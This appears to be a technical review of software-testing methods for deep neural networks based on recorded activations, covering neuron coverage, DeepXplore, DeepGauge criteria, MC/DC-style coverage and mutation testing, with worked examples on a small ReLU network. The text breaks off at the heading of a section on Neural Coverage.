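# Analysing Deep Neural Networks Through Their Internal Activations

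## How a neural network runs and what can be recorded

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Programmers write the code that runs the layers, but a training procedure sets the rules for telling, for example, a picture of a face from a picture of a car. It does this by adjusting a large collection of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a set of examples.

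Driving systems, malware detectors and medical software contain deep neural networks, and their makers have to test them. They usually feed in inputs with known answers and count the wrong outputs. Some software engineering researchers also record what the layers compute on the way to the output, and use the recordings to choose tests, raise alarms or look for the cause of an error. One branch of this work measures how much of a network's behaviour a set of inputs exercises. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) found 89 papers on this branch alone, the earliest from 2017.

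### A program whose logic lies in its weights

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero: relu(z) = max(0, z). The function's output is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons form layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before it. The layers between the first and the last are called hidden layers. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

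*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao et al., 2017) compares the forward pass with the execution of ordinary software. Each neuron transforms the outputs of earlier neurons, much as each statement in a program transforms the results of earlier statements. A network has no explicit branches, but a neuron with a low output has little influence on the neurons after it, and a neuron at zero has none. A zero in a ReLU network is therefore somewhat like a branch not taken. As long as the same neurons stay at zero, the network is a linear function of its input.

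A network with two inputs and three hidden neurons is large enough to show what this means for testing:

- h1 = relu(x1 − x2)
- h2 = relu(x2 − x1)
- h3 = relu(x1 + x2 − 1)
- score A = h1 + h2
- score B = h3 + 0.5

The network outputs the label with the higher score. Score A equals the distance between the two inputs, so the network outputs A when x1 and x2 are far enough apart. The neuron h3 increases the distance required for A when the sum of the inputs exceeds 1.

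| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | h3 | Score A | Score B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.4) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | B |
| (0.4, 0.5) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | B |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | B |

The inputs (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5) are close together and receive the same label and scores, so a tester who compares only inputs and outputs has no reason to keep both. Inside the network, one activates h1 and the other activates h2. This difference is harmless because the network's rule treats x1 and x2 alike and needs one neuron for each order of the two numbers. Large networks contain many such differences, and anyone who reads their internals should expect most of them not to affect correctness.

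### Why code coverage says little

Testers of ordinary software often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during a test. A line that never runs may hide a bug that the test cannot expose. Code coverage is not useful for a neural network because every input runs the same lines. In the example network, any input executes all five lines of Python. Counting branches inside the ReLU function would not help either, because a single input can exercise both branches. For example, the input (0.5, 0.4) produces a positive sum at h1 and a negative one at h2.

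Pei and colleagues compared code coverage with the share of neurons activated in fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets: handwritten digits, photographs, driving video, PDF files and Android apps. They report that for most of these networks, one randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. When they ran ten random inputs through each network, code coverage was 100% in all fifteen, but the share of neurons that at least one input activated ranged from 0.3% in ResNet50, a large photograph classifier, to 33.1% in a small digit classifier.

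Part of that gap arises because they rescaled each layer's outputs to the range from 0 to 1 and counted a neuron as active only above 0.75, which is a high threshold. The contrast does not depend entirely on that choice. The full set of 10,000 test digits activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in the three digit classifiers, while the full set of test PDFs activated every neuron in the malware detectors. Code coverage is the same for all these test suites, so it cannot rank them. Neuron activity varies between suites, but that alone does not show that it tracks anything a tester cares about.

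Pei and colleagues also compared the active neurons in LeNet-5, a digit classifier with 268 neurons, for 100 pairs of images of the same digit and 100 pairs of different digits. Each image activated about 84 neurons. Images of the same digit had 74.2 active neurons in common on average, and images of different digits had 45.9. Pei and colleagues conclude that active neurons reflect the rules the network has learned. A more sceptical reading is that much of the difference between sets of active neurons follows the class of the image, which the output label already gives. Within a class, about ten of the 84 neurons active for one image are inactive for another.

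### Recording an activation trace

An activation trace is a record of the activations of chosen neurons or layers while the network processes one input. In the example, the hidden layer's trace for the input (0.5, 0.4) is (0.1, 0, 0). In a real network, whoever records the trace has to decide at which points in the computation to record, how to condense the data and how much to keep. Each decision changes what later analysis can find.

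The usual tool is a hook, a function that the software framework calls whenever a chosen layer finishes its computation. According to the PyTorch documentation page *torch.nn.modules.module.register module forward hook*, the hook receives the layer, its input and its output, and installing it returns a handle for removing it. The hook then copies the output to memory or disk. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which examines how language models recover from corrupted text, also detaches each copy from the records the framework keeps for training, so that the framework does not retain them. Pei and colleagues used a feature of TensorFlow, another framework, that lets the user declare any intermediate neuron to be the output of a smaller network with the same input.

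A PyTorch hook can change a layer's output as well as read it, so a careless one alters the computation under study. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a study of language models on physics questions, ran pass/fail checks on its recording code before any experiment, including a check that repeated runs agree. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) describes a subtler problem. Some training software saves memory by discarding activations and recomputing them when needed. A hook then fires twice for one input, and a program that counts activations counts double unless it marks the second pass and skips it.

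The choice of layer affects which errors a monitor can detect. Early layers of an image classifier tend to respond to edges and colours, and later ones to parts such as noses or wheels. In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021) compared the activations in each of a digit classifier's three convolutional layers with those of the training images to find which digit they resembled most. For an image of a 6 that the network mislabelled as 1, the closest matches from first layer to last were 1, 6 and 6, so a monitor on the first layer alone would have missed the error. For an image of a 3 that it labelled correctly, they were 3, 3 and 2, so a monitor on the last layer alone would have raised a false alarm. Xiao and colleagues therefore search for the best combination of layers separately for each class.

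Studies of language models can mean different quantities by "a layer's activations". Most language models are transformers, in which each layer computes two updates and adds them to a running vector called the residual stream. One update comes from an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and the other comes from a feed-forward block. A hook on the whole layer records the running vector, and a hook on the attention block records only that block's contribution. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* stores both and treats them as separate quantities, while *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) uses only the layer's full output.

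**Averaging over maps.** Image networks consist largely of convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image. Each filter produces a map, called a channel, and Deep Learning with Python's *Chapter 10*, from an online textbook, describes the dimensions of the layer's output as width, height and channels. Many tools treat a channel as a single neuron and average it over all positions. *Source code for mindarmour.fuzz_testing.model_coverage_metrics*, from a testing library for the MindSpore framework, takes this mean before it applies the threshold for an active neuron. Xiao and colleagues also average each map, then drop neurons whose values hardly vary over the training data. Averaging leaves far fewer values to record, but it can hide strong local responses. For example, a map of 8 by 8 positions with an activation of 6.4 at one position and zero elsewhere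 has a mean of 0.1, which many thresholds would count as inactive.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it computes a vector for each token, called the hidden state. An answer of a thousand tokens therefore has a thousand hidden states per layer, and the researcher must choose among them or combine them. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) tests whether hidden states can be used to predict that a model will call an external tool. It takes the state just before the model begins its written reasoning, at the start of the reasoning, at several points from 5% to 75% of the way through, and at the end. All of these come from a single forward pass over the finished text, because a token's hidden state in such models depends only on that token and the ones before it. The position strongly affects how a result should be interpreted, because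 a state from before the answer can support a forecast, while one from the answer's last token may simply encode what the model has already written.

*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates the size of a recording by multiplying the number of tokens, the width of the hidden state, the number of layers and the number of kinds of activation. For one kind of activation, 1,500 tokens in a model with 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers produce about 980 million numbers, or 1.97 gigabytes at two bytes each. A test suite of a thousand such texts would fill about two terabytes. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer* stored about three terabytes, most of it hidden states and quantities derived from them. Saving the states slowed text generation substantially, and the local runs took weeks to months. *Confidence Without Cause* estimated that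 recording two fairly small models at only two positions in each prompt would take up to 1.57 terabytes, so it extracted the data in stages.

Researchers save space by summarising activations before storing them. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) keeps each neuron's count and mean activation over many prompts, and stores separate values for each prompt only for a selection of the concepts it examines. Storing separate values for all the concepts would have taken 890 gigabytes instead of 147. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) records only the length of the vector from each component at each token. Both methods lose information a tester might want, since a mean over prompts doesn't show which prompt went wrong and a length doesn't show which way the vector points.

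**Access.** All of these procedures require a copy of the network that the researcher can run and modify. A company that offers a model only through a web interface returns text, sometimes with probabilities, but not activations. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer* queried such models for calibration, but took hidden states only from models with public weights that could be run locally.

### Failing inputs, adversarial examples and faults

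A failing input is an input on which the network's output is wrong, and a fault is the defect that causes failures. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) makes the same distinction, defining a failure as a departure from correct service and a fault as its root cause. In conventional software, a wrong result proves that a bug exists. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) points out that a misclassified image need not indicate a bug in a network, because a trained classifier is not expected to be right every time. The image may be blurred, ambiguous, or one of the few per cent that a sound model gets wrong.

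The number of failing inputs is also a poor measure of how many faults a network has. Pei and colleagues note that one can produce many failing images with the same root cause by slightly changing one of them. *DeepGD* (2023), a method for selecting tests, groups similar misclassified inputs into clusters and counts each cluster as one estimated fault. This count is closer to what a developer wants to know, but each cluster is only a guess at a common cause and does not identify a line of code or a weight.

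An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, slightly, so that a network that handled the original correctly gets it wrong. The alteration is small so that the right answer stays the same and nobody has to label the new input. For the input (0.75, 0.2), the example network's score for A is 0.55 and its score for B is 0.5, so the label is A. Moving each number by 0.03, to (0.72, 0.23), lowers score A to 0.49 and changes the label to B. If a person would call both inputs A, the second is an adversarial example. The only active hidden neuron is h1 for both inputs, so a record of which neurons are active would be the same for both, even though the label changes. For the earlier pair, (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5), the active neurons changed but the label did not.

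Faults can enter a neural network at any stage of its development. For *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues examined 1,059 discussions and code changes from GitHub and the question site Stack Overflow and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. They stress that a network can be faulty even if its code has no bugs, for instance because a learning parameter is badly set or the training set is unrepresentative. Their catalogue has five main categories: the model's structure, the shape and format of its data, training, the use of graphics processors, and calls to the framework. *TopoMap* (2025) summarises their definition of a fault as an inadequacy caused by a human mistake during development or training.

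Some of these faults stop the program at once, while others raise no error. One interviewee had loaded data with the channel dimension first, where the network expected it last, and the program still ran. Another found that changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, by one or two orders of magnitude changed accuracy by up to 10 to 15%. The interviews also revealed different faults from the online material. Insufficient training data came up 14 times in the interviews and never online, and wrong labels came up 12 times in the interviews and once online. Collecting faults only from code repositories will therefore underrepresent those that originate in data.

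A network can learn a rule from its training data that appears correct until conditions change. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) deliberately created such a fault with a training set that labelled every building under a clear sky "palace" and every building under a cloudy sky "castle". The defect comes from the examples and enters the weights through training, even though the training program contains no errors.

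A sound network can also become faulty when developers convert it to another framework so that it can run on a particular device. They often convert models through an exchange format called ONNX. Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2023), in *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, analysed 200 reported issues in ONNX converters. About 75% of the defects arose in the stage that translates individual operations, and in 33% of the reported failures the converter had produced a model that computes something different from the original. *An Empirical Study of Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models* (2022) compared converted models with their originals and found that conversion changed no labels in most cases, but changed many for two image classifiers in Apple's CoreML format. Conversion faults are unusual because a correct version of the model exists, so a developer can compare the two models'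 activation traces layer by layer.

A network can have several faults at once. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) examined the repairs in public collections of faulty models and assigned more than one fault type to any repair that changed several elements of the model, such as both an activation function and the measure of error that training minimises. A method that claims to locate "the" fault in such a model has an ill-defined target.

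### Mutants as stand-ins for faults

Real faults are scarce and hard to reproduce, so researchers make artificial ones. A mutant is a copy of a model, or of the program or data used to train it, with a deliberately inserted fault. An input kills the mutant if the original network gets it right but the mutant doesn't. A test suite is better if it kills more mutants.

Suppose the example network's original labels are correct, and we create a mutant by removing h2 from score A, so that the score is just h1. The input (1, 0) still gets label A. The input (0, 1) now has a score A of 0 and gets label B, so it kills the mutant. The inputs (0.1, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.8) also kill it, so one fault causes three failures. The input (0.5, 0.4) can't reveal the fault because it leaves h2 at zero. The input (0.4, 0.5) activates h2, but its label remains B. An input exposes this fault only if it activates h2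 strongly enough to change the label. Methods that only count active neurons check whether h2 is active, but not whether its activation is strong enough to change the label.

Mutation tools work either before or after training. Pre-training tools change the data or the training script, for example by relabelling some images, deleting examples or lowering the learning rate, and then train the model from scratch. Post-training tools alter the trained network by adding noise to weights, silencing a neuron, flipping the sign of its activation or removing a layer. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites earlier measurements in which the post-training approach was about 61 and 150 times faster.

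Ahmed and colleagues then tested how well mutants resemble 86 real faults from four public collections. Training involves chance, so they worked with five instances of each model and gave every test input a killing probability, the share of the five pairs of original and altered model in which the input exposed the change. Write M(t) for the killing probability of test input t on the mutant and F(t) for its killing probability on the model with the real fault. Their two measures are:

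- coupling strength = Σ min(M(t), F(t)) / Σ M(t)
- overlap = Σ min(M(t), F(t)) / Σ max(M(t), F(t))

Suppose there are two test inputs. The first has a killing probability of 0.6 on both the mutant and the real fault, and the second has a killing probability of 0 on the mutant and 0.8 on the fault. Coupling strength is 0.6/0.6 = 1, because any input that kills the mutant also exposes the fault. Overlap is only 0.6/1.4, or 0.43, because the second input can expose the fault but can't kill the mutant.

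Pre-training mutants had the highest median coupling strength for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median overlap for 64, with ties counted in their favour, and statistical tests confirmed the advantage on both measures. Even so, their resemblance to real faults is modest. For most ways of making pre-training mutants, the median coupling strength was above 0.5, but the median overlap was between about 0.15 and 0.25. For post-training mutants, the median overlap stayed below 0.20. A mutant and the real fault it stands for fail largely on different inputs. Detecting mutants, especially post-training ones, which take little compute to make, is an easier and somewhat different task from detecting real faults.

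### The comparison with inputs and outputs

Anyone who proposes to record activations has to show that they reveal something that output-side information, which is easier to collect, does not. Output-side information consists of the input, the answer, the probabilities that the network assigns to the answer and, for a language model, repeated samples of the answer.

Xiao and colleagues give two reasons for doubting that this is enough. They argue that distances between raw inputs are a poor guide to similarity when the inputs are complex, because the network's purpose is to extract the relevant features. They also found that a network's confidence can mislead. For the image classifier VGG-16, 75% of the wrong predictions had a top probability above 70%, and 63% had one above 80%. The probabilities therefore can't be taken at face value, but they might still help separate right answers from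 wrong ones. If nearly all correct predictions had a top probability of 99%, an alarm that flagged anything below 98% might work well even on a badly overconfident network.

Activations can also add only so much in principle. The input and the weights determine every activation, so anyone who has both can recompute the activations, which contain no new evidence about the world. The network computes its output from the last hidden layer, so that layer contains all the information in the output scores and usually more. Any advantage must come from distinctions that the network computes but drops before the output, and a simple rule must be able to detect them. Whether such distinctions exist in a given case has to be tested. A fair test gives a method that uses activations and one that uses only outputs the same inputs and the same number of known answers, then measures how many more failing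 inputs or faults the activations help to find.

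## Neuron coverage: counting what a test suite activates

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one input in a test suite activates. Pei and colleagues proposed it in 2017 as part of DeepXplore, a tool that generates test inputs and uses the count to steer its search. For a test suite T, a set of neurons N, the activation out(n, x) of neuron n on input x, and a threshold t that the tester chooses:

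NCov(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

The formula in their paper has "for all" where this one has "for at least one", but their text and experiments use the version given here. With a threshold of 0, the input (1, 0) alone gives the example network a coverage of 1/3, because it activates only h1. Adding (0, 1) activates h2 and raises coverage to 2/3. Adding (0.5, 0.4) doesn't change coverage, because h1 is already counted. Coverage never falls as a suite grows, so large suites tend to score higher than small ones regardless of test quality.

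### How DeepXplore generates tests

A tester who creates new images also needs the right answers, and paying people to label every image is expensive. DeepXplore avoids the expense by running several networks trained for the same task. When they give one image different labels, at least one of them is wrong. The tool starts from ordinary unlabelled inputs, called seeds, and alters them until the networks disagree:

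1. Take a seed x to which all the networks give the same label, c.
2. Choose one network, j, at random. The search will try to change this network's label and keep the others' labels as they are.
3. In each network, choose a neuron n that no test has activated so far.
4. Compute how the objective below changes with each number in the input (its gradient).
5. Adjust the gradient so that the altered input stays realistic, and move the input a small step in that direction.
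6. Repeat from step 3 until network j's label differs from the others'. Save the input as a test, record which neurons it activated, and go on to the next seed. Stop when coverage reaches a chosen target.

The objective has three parts. Write F_k(x)[c] for the probability that network k gives to label c, and f_n(x) for the activation of the chosen neuron:

objective(x) = Σ F_k(x)[c] over all k ≠ j − λ1 · F_j(x)[c] + λ2 · f_n(x)

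The first part increases with the probability that the other networks give the label, the second increases as network j's probability for that label falls, and the third increases with the activation of a neuron that has not yet been activated. The constants λ1 and λ2 weight the second and third parts. Suppose there are two networks and the constants are those used in the image experiments, λ1 = 1 and λ2 = 0.1. If the first network gives "car" a probability of 0.9, network j gives it 0.8, and the chosen neuron has an activation of 0.2, the objective is 0.9 − 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.12. If a few steps later these values are 0.85, 0.4 and 0.6, the objective has risen to 0.51, and network j may already give another label a higher probability than "car".

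DeepXplore uses gradients to change the input while holding the weights fixed, which is the reverse of what training does. It needs full access to every network to compute these gradients.

Without step 5, the search could produce images that no camera would take. Pei and colleagues allowed three kinds of change to images: making every pixel lighter or darker by the same amount, covering one small rectangle, and adding several tiny black patches that resemble dirt on a lens. For Android apps, the tool could only add entries to the manifest, the file that declares an app's permissions and components, so the app would keep working. These rules make a disagreement meaningful, because a photograph of a car should still show a car after the lighting changes.

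### What DeepXplore found

Pei and colleagues ran 2,000 seeds for each of their fifteen networks. The number of inputs that caused disagreement ranged from 789 for one PDF malware detector to all 2,000 for each of the three Android detectors. One steering network correctly turned left on a road image but turned right, towards the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. On average, the tool took about a second on a laptop to find a disagreement. Its tests covered 34.4% more neurons than the same number of randomly chosen inputs, and 33.2% more than adversarial examples.

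They also added 100 of the new inputs to the training data of three digit classifiers, labelling them by majority vote among the networks. This improved accuracy by 1 to 3% more than adding random or adversarial images did. In another experiment, they trained one digit classifier on data in which 30% of the 9s were labelled 1, and another on correctly labelled data. They generated inputs that the first classified as 1 and the second as 9, then searched for the training images most similar to those inputs, which identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images. This method comes closer to locating a fault than counting failures does, but it requires a copy of the network trained on correctly labelled data.

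To test how much of this success is due to neuron coverage, Pei and colleagues ran the digit experiment three times with the coverage term in the objective and three times without it.

| Run | Coverage without / with the term | Disagreements without / with | Average distance from the seed without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% / 70.6% | 871 / 776 | 237.9 / 283.3 |
| 2 | 66.7% / 67.8% | 789 / 680 | 194.6 / 253.2 |
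| 3 | 68.9% / 70.2% | 734 / 658 | 170.8 / 182.7 |

The coverage term raised coverage by little more than one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by about a tenth. Pei and colleagues consider this worthwhile because the images became more diverse, and many disagreements can share one cause. But they measured diversity as the distance between each new image and its seed. A set of images all darkened heavily in the same way would score well, so the experiment doesn't show that the tests exposed more kinds of error. Most of what the tool found came from the search for disagreement, which doesn't need hidden activations.

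Comparing networks also has limits. It misses any mistake that all the networks share, and if they are nearly identical, the search for a disagreement may take too long. DeepXplore found no disagreement in 1,000 steps between two digit classifiers whose training sets differed by a single image. When the sets differed by 10,000 of the 60,000 images, it needed about 257 steps on average.

Full neuron coverage was easy to reach. DeepXplore covered every neuron of the digit classifiers in about seven seconds from nine seeds, and every neuron of the photograph classifiers in about 45 seconds from 35 seeds. These figures exclude the fully connected layers, some of whose neurons are very hard to activate. Because so few inputs are enough to reach it, full coverage is of little use for telling a thorough test suite from a superficial one.

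### Dividing a neuron's range into sections

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) traced some of the weakness to the single threshold. Neurons differ in their usual range, so one neuron may pass the threshold on almost every input while another never reaches it. DeepXplore's rescaling adds to the problem because it uses the layer's lowest and highest activations for each input separately. A neuron with an activation of 1 is rescaled to 0.5 when the layer's activations are 0, 1 and 2, but to 0.1 when they are 0, 1 and 10. A threshold of 0.25 would count the neuron as active only in the first case.

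Ma and colleagues instead run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest activation of each neuron, low_n and high_n. They call the values in between the neuron's major function region and the values outside it the corner-case region. Three of their criteria build on these limits:

- **k-multisection neuron coverage** divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections. The score is the number of sections that the test suite reaches, summed over all neurons and divided by k × |N|.
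- **Neuron boundary coverage** counts the neurons that some test pushes above high_n, adds those that some test pushes below low_n, and divides by 2 × |N|.
- **Strong neuron activation coverage** counts only the neurons that some test pushes above high_n, and divides by |N|.

Suppose a neuron's activations on the training data ranged from 0 to 4, and this range is divided into four sections of width 1. Three tests with activations of 0.5, 0.7 and 3.2 cover two of the four sections, or 50%, because the first two activations fall in the same section. A fourth test with an activation of 5 is outside the range, so it doesn't change this score. It does count towards boundary coverage, which includes the regions above and below the range, so the test covers one of the two. It also counts towards strong activation coverage, which includes only the region above.

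If this is a ReLU neuron, its activation can't fall below 0, so no test can reach the lower outer region and its boundary coverage can't exceed one half. Ma and colleagues found that strong activation coverage was usually higher than boundary coverage, and suspected the ReLU's shape was the reason.

**Top-k neuron coverage** is the share of all neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one input. It needs no training data. In the example network with k = 1, h1, h2 and h3 have the highest activations for the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) respectively, so the three inputs together cover the whole hidden layer. A related measure, top-k neuron patterns, counts the different combinations of top-k neurons across all layers.

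Ma and colleagues tested whether these scores reflect failures by generating adversarial examples and adding them to the ordinary test images. They used four attack methods on three digit classifiers and three of those methods on two photograph classifiers. The scores rose in most cases. For the digit classifier LeNet-4, one attack raised 10,000-section coverage from 39.7% to 52.3%, boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2% and strong activation coverage from 13.5% to 27.7%. Neuron coverage, measured at four thresholds, hardly changed.

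Ma and colleagues take the rise as a sign that their criteria respond to defects, but their experiment can't separate this from the effect of a larger test set. Each combined set had twice as many images as the original, and they didn't test adding the same number of new ordinary images. The effect of size can be large. Each input falls into at most one section per neuron, so when a neuron has 10,000 sections, the 5,000 ordinary photographs could cover at most half of them. Adding 5,000 more images of any kind removes that limit. The problem is clearest in the pattern counts. In both photograph classifiers, 5,000 images produced 4,999 different patterns of top neurons, so the measure was little more than a count of the images.

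Results for the individual attacks also weaken the link. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for very small changes that still cause an error, left LeNet-4's strong activation coverage at 13.5% and raised boundary coverage in the photograph classifier VGG-19 only from 2.8% to 2.9%. Although the added images were made to fool the network, they rarely drove neurons outside their training range. Ma and colleagues caution that higher coverage does not necessarily reveal new defects.

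The score depends on the chosen number of sections, value of k and margin around the training range. Neural Coverage, a later criterion, avoids such settings by measuring the spread of a layer's activations.

### Combinations of neurons

Neuron coverage and most of the DeepGauge criteria treat each neuron separately, although neurons affect the output through their connections. Guo and colleagues' survey of coverage methods found that criteria that follow activity across several layers are now slightly more common than criteria for single neurons. Other criteria look at combinations within one layer. DeepCT does this with combinatorial testing, which checks small groups of settings together rather than every possible combination. Even groups of two produce many combinations to test, because a layer of 78 neurons has 3,003 pairs, each with four on/off combinations.

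**MC/DC for networks.** Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, is a rule from avionics testing, where the standard DO-178C requires it for highly critical software. It applies to decisions that combine several true-or-false conditions. Each condition must be shown to change the decision on its own. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate it with the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4", for which four tests are enough:

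| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 alone make each condition, and the decision, true once and false once. But tests 2 and 3 differ only in the first condition, tests 3 and 4 only in the second, and tests 1 and 4 only in the third. The decision changes within each of these three pairs, so the tester knows which condition changed it.

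Sun and colleagues treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Their main criterion, sign-sign coverage, considers pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. Two inputs cover a pair if, from one input to the other, the earlier neuron is the only one in its layer to switch on or off, and the later neuron also switches. The score is the share of pairs that the test suite covers. Three variants replace one or both switches with a large change in value, such as a doubling, because a neuron can strongly influence the next layer without switching.

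This captures more than neuron coverage, but it is less like MC/DC than it appears. In one worked example from Sun and colleagues, a layer has three neurons whose sums before the ReLU are 0.4, 0 and −0.1 for one input and −1, 2 and −1 for another. Only the first neuron switches, because they count a sum of exactly 0 as on. A neuron in the next layer goes from 0.8 to −14 and switches off, so the pair formed by it and the first neuron counts as covered. But the −14 comes from the second neuron, which rose from 0 to 2 and has a connection weight of −7. If only the first neuron had changed, the sum would have gone from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as on. The pair counts as covered even though the second neuron caused the switch, because the criterion holds the other neurons' on/off states fixed but not their values.

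The criterion takes a lot of computation because there are so many pairs. One of the digit classifiers in the experiments has 260 hidden neurons, in layers of 78, 62, 73 and 47, which form 12,793 pairs between adjacent layers. For small networks, Sun and colleagues find suitable inputs by linear programming, an efficient method for optimising under linear constraints. This works because a ReLU network is linear as long as the same neurons stay on. A call to their solver took between 0.5 and 0.9 seconds, so one call per pair in this classifier would take about 2.7 hours. Keeping only the ten strongest incoming connections of each neuron reduced the work and gave similar results. For the much larger VGG-16, they switched to a gradient search, which can fail to find an input even if one exists, and tested a sample of 2,000 pairs of neuron groups.

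On ten networks that classify digits, tests generated this way reached 86.7% to 100% sign-sign coverage, and 5.8% to 18.9% of the test pairs contained an adversarial example. The solver always looked for the smallest change to the image, so some of these adversarial examples are due to the search rather than the coverage criterion.

In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues measured the coverage of ordinary test images, first using only images of the digit 0, then adding the 1s, and so on. In all ten networks, the zeros alone gave more than 90% neuron coverage and more than 90% multisection coverage with two sections. Sign-sign coverage started low and rose steadily with each digit, so a tester could use it to notice that a suite is missing nine of the ten digits. Counting the labels would reveal the same gap with much less effort, so sign-sign coverage would be more useful if it also detected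 missing variety within a class.

**Neuron path coverage.** Whether a neuron is on or off usually has little effect on the answer, so *NPC* (2022) considers only neurons that matter to a decision. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score backwards among the neurons according to how much each contributed. The most relevant neurons in successive layers form a critical decision path. In the example network, this path would run through h1 to score A for the input (1, 0), through h2 to score A for (0, 1), and through h3 to score B for (1, 1).

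*NPC* groups inputs with similar paths and derives two criteria from the groups. The structure-based criterion measures how many of the different paths a test suite follows, and the activation-based one measures how widely the activations along each path vary. Both reflect how the network reaches an answer more closely than a count over all neurons does, but they also require access to the weights, an additional backward calculation for each input, and training data sorted by class. Guo and colleagues note that because the method depends on classes, it does not apply directly to a network that predicts a number, such as a steering angle.

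A path also represents only what neurons contribute. For the input (0.5, 0.4), the winning score B is 0.5, and all of it comes from the constant, so there is no path to follow.

**Causal coverage.** Sign-sign coverage can attribute a change to the wrong neuron. A 2023 criterion by Ji and colleagues, which Guo and colleagues summarise, models cause and effect directly, using a graph in which an edge from one neuron to another means that the first neuron's activation affects the second's. The tester infers this graph from the network's runs on the test suite and compares it with a reference graph. The score depends on which reference edges the tests can falsify. Unlike neuron path coverage, this criterion does not need class labels, so it also suits networks that predict numbers.

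The tester must first obtain a trustworthy reference graph, and there are at least as many candidate edges as pairs in sign-sign coverage. Even a perfect score would mean only that the tests had exercised the influences between neurons, and a real influence can still lead to a wrong answer.

### A fault that full coverage misses

The example network can show how a suite with full neuron coverage misses a serious fault. The inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) activate h1, h2 and h3 respectively, so neuron coverage is 100%. Now make a faulty copy by changing the constant in score B from +0.5 to −0.5:

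| Input | Active neurons | Scores A and B, original | Label | Scores A and B, faulty copy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | h1 | 1 and 0.5 | A | 1 and −0.5 | A |
| (0, 1) | h2 | 1 and 0.5 | A | 1 and −0.5 | A |
| (1, 1) | h3 | 0 and 1.5 | B | 0 and 0.5 | B |
| (0, 0) | none | 0 and 0.5 | B | 0 and −0.5 | A |

The first three inputs pass on the faulty copy. The input (0, 0) fails, but it activates no hidden neuron, so it adds no coverage. A tool that keeps only inputs that raise coverage would discard it.

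If both inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, the faulty copy mislabels three quarters of the possible inputs. A tester who ignored the internals and tried three inputs at random would miss the fault only about once in 64 attempts, and so would probably do better here than one who stopped at full coverage.

Under some of the finer criteria, (0, 0) still adds no coverage. The three passing inputs already give full top-1 coverage, and full multisection coverage with two sections per neuron. They also cover every on/off combination of two neurons that (0, 0) produces, since each pair is off together for one of the three inputs. Counting combinations of all three neurons would make (0, 0) add coverage, because no passing input turns all three off. But (0.5, 0.4), which also fails on the faulty copy, would still add none, because it activates only h1, as the passing input (1, 0) does.

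Using four sections per neuron would expose this fault, because full coverage would require an input for which h1 lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and the faulty copy mislabels every such input. Whether the test suite must expose a fault depends on the size of the error. If the constant were 0.45 instead of 0.5, only inputs close to the boundary between A and B would change label, and a suite could reach all four sections of every neuron without including any of those inputs.

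In this example the fault comes after the hidden layer, so the original and the copy have the same hidden activations. Any criterion based only on these activations therefore gives a test suite the same score on both networks. Such a criterion can influence which inputs the tester tries, but the tester still has to know the correct outputs to discover that one of the networks is wrong.

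## Neural Coverage: measuring the spread of a layer's activations

Neural Coverage (NLC) scores a test suite by how widely the activations in each layer spread and how strongly they vary together. It has no threshold for when a neuron counts as active. Yuan, Pang and Wang proposed NLC in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) and presented it at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2023. At the same conference in 2026, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues argued in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC does not qualify as a coverage criterion. Yuan and colleagues have apparently not published a reply.

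### The case against thresholds

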